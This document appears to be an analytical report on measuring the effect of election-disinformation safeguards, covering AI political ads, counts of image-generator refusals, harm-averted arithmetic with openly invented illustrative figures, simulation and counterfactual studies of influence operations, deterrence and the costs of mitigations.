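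By March 2026, 28 states had passed legislation on AI in political advertisements, but most of it dealt with disclosure rather than bans, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Of the advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by May, 48% carried an AI disclaimer. By October the share had fallen to 27%. Sponsors may have become less careful, or the researchers' wider search may have found more unlabelled advertisements.

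Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos because they thought voters' dislike of such videos would make the technology a liability, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026).

Advertisements are the easiest political content to track, so growth in those made with AI cannot show what harm occurred in private messages. It does show that many more people in politics now know how to use AI tools.

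### What a count of refused requests shows

In the month before the November 2024 presidential election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden, JD Vance and Tim Walz, according to Clegg. OpenAI estimated that it rejected more than 250,000 such requests in the same month. These are the best-known figures that companies have offered as evidence of protection. They count rejected requests, so their sum of more than 840,000 is not the number of deepfakes that voters would otherwise have seen.

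OpenAI's rule covered images of any real person, so a request for an image of Joe Biden on a birthday card counted the same as one of him being arrested. Neither company said how many people made the requests, or how many similar requests its tool had accepted. Greene et al. compared OpenAI's total with the hundreds of political deepfakes that researchers had recorded over two years. Either the refusals stopped nearly all attempts at deception or, more plausibly, few of the people who asked planned to deceive anyone.

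The number of deceptive posts the refusals prevented depends on several figures the companies have not published. The percentages below are invented, and both calculations start from Meta's 590,000 refusals.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests left after removing repeats (half) | 295,000 | 295,000 |
| Share intended to deceive | 2%: 5,900 | 20%: 59,000 |
| Share whose makers could not use another tool | 10%: 590 | 100%: 59,000 |
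| Share that somebody would have published | 10%: 59 | 10%: 5,900 |

The same count of refusals produces a low estimate of 59 posts and a high estimate of 5,900. The calculation does not estimate how many people would have seen the posts, so even 5,900 may have reached almost nobody.

The number of refusals can also change without a matching change in how well the safeguard works. Refusals go up if a company widens its rule from deceptive pictures of candidates to all pictures of candidates, but the harm averted may not change. If people learn that a tool refuses such requests and stop asking, refusals go down even though the safeguard works as well as before.

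Companies publish better figures for other measures than for refusals. Clegg reports that Meta's voting reminders appeared more than a billion times during the US general election and that people clicked on them more than 20 million times, or roughly once per 50 appearances. These figures measure activity rather than turnout, but they do give a click rate. Equivalent figures for refusals would include the number of distinct users refused, the number of similar requests accepted, and a random sample of refused requests that outside reviewers had sorted by apparent purpose.

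A refusal may also leave the rest of an operation running. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which suggests that those operations were already under way.

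### Calculating harm averted

The quantity that evaluators want is

harm averted = harm expected without the mitigation − harm that occurred − harm that displacement put back

To use the formula they need a measure of harm. Views are a crude one, but they are often the only one available.

Suppose a platform removes an influence operation when its posts have 20,000 views. To estimate what would have happened next, evaluators find 100 similar operations that nobody removed. Of these, 98 ended with 50,000 views each and two reached 15 million each.

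The typical operation would have gained another 30,000 views. But the average total is

0.98 × 50,000 + 0.02 × 15,000,000 = 49,000 + 300,000 = 349,000

so the average gain is 349,000 − 20,000 = 329,000 views, eleven times the typical one. Nearly all of it comes from two operations. If half of the prevented views moved to other platforms, the harm averted falls to about 165,000 views.

The platform could truthfully say that the operation it removed would most likely have had little effect, and also that removing such operations prevents a lot of harm on average. The first statement describes the typical operation, while the second describes the mean, which a few very harmful operations can raise far above the typical case.

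The rate at which operations take off is very uncertain. Two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.24% and 7%.

| True rate of taking off | Expected total views | Views prevented | After half moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 86,000 | 66,000 | 33,000 |
| 2% | 349,000 | 329,000 | 165,000 |
| 7% | 1.1 million | 1.08 million | 540,000 |

The highest estimate is about 16 times the lowest. This range reflects only chance and is calculated as if operations that took off would always reach exactly 15 million views. If one of the two that took off had reached 150 million instead, the average total would have been about 1.7 million.

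More data would help. If several companies pooled their records and found that ten of 500 operations took off, the plausible rate would be about 1% to 3.7%, and the expected total would be roughly 190,000 to 600,000 views. Few companies have that many cases. Meta removed around 20 new covert operations in 2024, according to Clegg.

The choice of comparison operations matters as much as their number. They should have reached 20,000 views at about the same age as the operation the platform removed, because an operation that stalled at 300 views is a poor guide to one that was still growing. Matching them on the Breakout Scale would also help. But operations that nobody removed often went unnoticed, and researchers find big ones more easily than small ones. If the evaluators had missed another 100 that ended at 50,000 views, the true rate would be 1%, and the average gain would be about 180,000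 views instead of 329,000.

Platforms could build a better list by reviewing old data. When investigators discover a network that has been running for three years, its records show what it looked like at 20,000 views and what happened to it afterward. Investigators could also run today's detection tools on data from past elections to look for operations they missed at the time.

If one voter changes sides for every 20,000 views, the margin moves by one vote for every 10,000. The average gain of 329,000 views would then move the margin by 33 votes, but no single operation would do that. An ordinary one would move it by three votes, and one that spread widely would move it by about 1,500. In a race with a margin of 1,000 votes, the removal had about a 2% chance of protecting the result, before allowing for displacement. An evaluator should therefore report both the expected harm and the chance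 that the harm would have changed the result.

The chance that at least one removed operation would have taken off grows with the number of takedowns. If a platform removes 50 such operations and each had a 2% chance of taking off, that probability is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. At the ends of the plausible range for the 2% figure, it would be 11% or 97%. The strongest claim a company can make is probably that it likely prevented at least one large operation, though it can't say which.

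### Simulating the missing comparison

Researchers can simulate the same election twice, once with an influence operation and once without. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this on a simulated social media platform where language models control every account.

Each of their main experiments used 13 pairs of runs with 10,000 simulated civilians. One run in each pair also had 1,000 operators, who planned a campaign, published posts and adapted to the results. When a civilian saw a relevant post, another language model judged how persuasive it was, and a fixed rule then updated the civilian's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10:

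change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition discount × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

The researchers compared how much opinions changed in each pair. The campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points in a separate experiment.

All of these shifts were statistically significant, meaning they were too consistent across the 13 pairs to be accidents of the simulation, but that doesn't show that real people would respond the same way. The size of the shifts also depends on the update rate, which the researchers choose. At an update rate of 0.05, a post with a persuasiveness of 0.5, a trust of 0.4, a weight and repetition discount of 1, and a confidence of 0.8 moves opinion by 0.008 points. At an update rate of 0.10, the same post moves opinion by 0.016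 points. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion" and that claims about the world outside the simulation would need calibration against real observations.

Some of those observations exist. In the study of Russian accounts on Twitter, 10% of users accounted for 98% of potential exposures, whereas about half of the civilians in the simulation interacted with an operator. A simulation with realistic exposure would probably show smaller average effects. Persuasion also fades over months in real people, but the simulation's update rule has no term for forgetting. A good test would be to simulate the eight-week chatbot experiment without giving the system the result, and check whether it produces a shift of about one point.

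A simulation that passed such tests could evaluate mitigations directly by adding a third run in which the platform removes the operators partway through. The existing results suggest that the timing of the removal would matter. Most of the movement in the experiment on Russia and insects came when operators first published their material, while in the one on public institutions it came later, when they were amplifying it. A takedown just before the amplification phase would have come too late to prevent most of the first effect but in time to prevent much of the second. Olejnik and colleagues list platform moderation among the scenarios still to build.

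Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making*, collected 539 cascades of Weibo posts and identified 120 events in which the authorities or others had intervened with an official announcement, "media guidance", a rebuttal of a rumour or action against accounts. Their model uses the first 12 hours of an event to predict attention, sentiment and polarisation over the next 24. To estimate the effect of an intervention, they keep the event's early history fixed, change the model's input to indicate that nobody intervened, and compare the result with the prediction that includes the intervention.

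By this method, media guidance and action against accounts reduced attention, and rebutting rumours increased it. But the authorities may have chosen to rebut the rumours that were already growing fastest, just as platforms may add moderators in the elections they consider riskiest. The model includes a step meant to keep it from detecting which events had an intervention, but this only reduced the leakage from 0.163 to 0.140, where zero means that the early history doesn't reveal whether an event had one. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out hidden differences between events with and without an intervention.

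Another of their tests raises a bigger doubt. When they removed all information about the intervention, the model's error on events with an intervention rose by less than 2%, from 0.0297 to 0.0302. A model that predicts almost as well without knowing what the authorities did can't have learned much about the effects of their actions. But only eight of the test events had an intervention, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

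Evaluators could check a model like this against events in which the intervention was assigned at random, or on which two platforms acted at different times. They would also need a different definition of success. Ren and colleagues treat less attention as better, so a government that buried a true story about vote-buying would score well. Two of the four researchers work for a Chinese state body that handles internet emergencies.

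### Deterrence

The calculation of harm averted covers operations that a company caught. It leaves out people who never tried because they expected to fail or feared punishment, and their restraint could have prevented more harm than all the takedowns combined.

Daepp and colleagues describe one case that comes close to a test. Indian fact-checkers saw use of ElevenLabs's voice-cloning software fall after the company introduced a $1 monthly fee. The fee was negligible, but paying it linked each user to a real-name account. The fall is the fact-checkers' impression, not a count, and some users may have switched to a free tool. The New Hampshire robocall cost $1 to make with the same software, so a small fee does not deter everyone.

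Comparing counts of fakes before and after a law, in states that adopted it and states that did not, could give a rough estimate of its deterrent effect. Suppose recorded deceptive fakes fall from 40 to 30 in the states with a new law and rise from 40 to 60 in similar states without one. The difference-in-differences estimate is that the law led to 30 fewer fakes. But a law might also lead people to post their fakes in private groups, where nobody records them, and those would be wrongly included in the estimate. Asking the makers would help to distinguish deterred fakes from hidden ones. Several founders of Indian AI start-ups told Daepp and her colleagues that they had turned down requests over legal worries, and a yearly survey of such firms could show whether the numbers of requests and refusals were changing.

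Companies sometimes describe displacement in terms that sound like deterrence. Clegg wrote that before the US election the Russian campaign Doppelganger had largely given up posting links to its websites on Meta's apps. But he also wrote that many of its brands were still active on X and Telegram and that it had quickly replaced many of the web addresses Meta had exposed. Meta was still blocking the campaign's attempts to reach Americans through its apps in October and November, so the operators had not given up on those apps either.

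### What mitigations cost

Mitigations do harm of their own, and an evaluation should subtract it:

net benefit = harm averted − harm the mitigation causes

The most familiar harm from mitigations is wrongful removal. Clegg conceded that Meta's error rates were too high and that it too often removed harmless content, but he gave no figures. The problem is worse because AI fakes are rare. In the invented detector study, a tool that classified 99% of ordinary posts correctly still flagged 99 of them along with 51 fakes. A platform that removed everything the tool flagged would delete nearly two ordinary posts for every fake.

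Rules that apply to everybody can restrict legitimate speech even when nobody makes a mistake. Meta blocked new political advertisements in the US during the last week of the 2024 campaign, saying there might not be time to contest new claims. That rule would also stop a candidate from buying a new advertisement to answer a fake that appeared that week. Image tools that refuse all pictures of politicians also refuse satire. Daepp and her colleagues favour tying AI tools to verified users, but warn that governments could use the verification records to suppress speech.

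Warnings about deepfakes can lead people to doubt what is real. In 2024, Trump and others claimed that pictures of Kamala Harris's crowds were AI-made. ISD's *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content* found that one widely shared image was authentic and that people were using it to support the false claim. A second image was AI-made and came from a parody account on X. Anyone who had heard about the second image had some reason to doubt the first.

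Researchers could measure how much a warning about deepfakes makes people distrust genuine videos by showing the warning to a random half of a group, then showing everyone a genuine video. Suppose 20% of the unwarned people call the video fake and 26% of the warned people do. If officials gave the same warning to a million voters who later saw the video, about 60,000 of them would wrongly reject it because of the warning. If the fake that prompted the warning had reached only 50,000 people, the warning would have misled more voters than it could have protected.
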